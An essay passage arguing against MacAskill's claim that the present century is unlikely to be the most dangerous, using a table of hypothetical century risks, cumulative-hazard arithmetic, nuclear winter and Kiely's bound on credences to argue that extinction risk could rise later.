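| Risk this century | Risk next century | Most dangerous century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001% | This one |
| 0.01% | 10% | The next |
| 5% | 20% | The next |
| 20% | 5% | This one |

Someone certain that we are not in the most dangerous century could rule out the first and last rows, but would still not know whether the present risk is 0.01% or 5%. In both remaining cases, the risk is about to rise. MacAskill himself allows that the risk could be high now and higher later.

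The length of the future limits the total danger, but not when the danger comes. If humanity has a 10% chance of lasting a billion years, its cumulative risk is 2.3. That could come from about 230 centuries at 1% each, or about 22 at 10% each. If those centuries were scattered at random among ten million, ours would almost certainly not be one of them. But the dangers of a technology begin when people invent it, and we know that nuclear weapons already exist, so a prior for a random century is no longer the right starting point for us.

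Nuclear winter shows what goes wrong if we ignore such knowledge. The amount of sunlight that smoke from burning cities would block does not depend on how many people might live in other galaxies a billion years from now. Yet before scientists had modelled the smoke, somebody could have argued that it could not threaten human survival, because that would make the twentieth century too special.

In one case, a low credence does limit the risk. Kiely points out that if the claim is only that this century is the most influential of those remaining, without assuming a long future, its probability can't be lower than the chance of extinction this century. Someone who gives that claim 0.5% must therefore put the chance of extinction at 0.5% or less. But they have to estimate the extinction risk before they can know that 0.5% is reasonable. The limit also applies only to this century, so the risk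 in the next could still be 10%.

Someone who accepts MacAskill's whole argument should expect the most influential time to be in the future. His main reason is that knowledge is growing, which can make people more influential even while the danger falls. But people could also be more influential later because they face greater dangers that they can do something about. His argument is therefore compatible with a rising hazard rate, and is no reason to expect the present rate to last.
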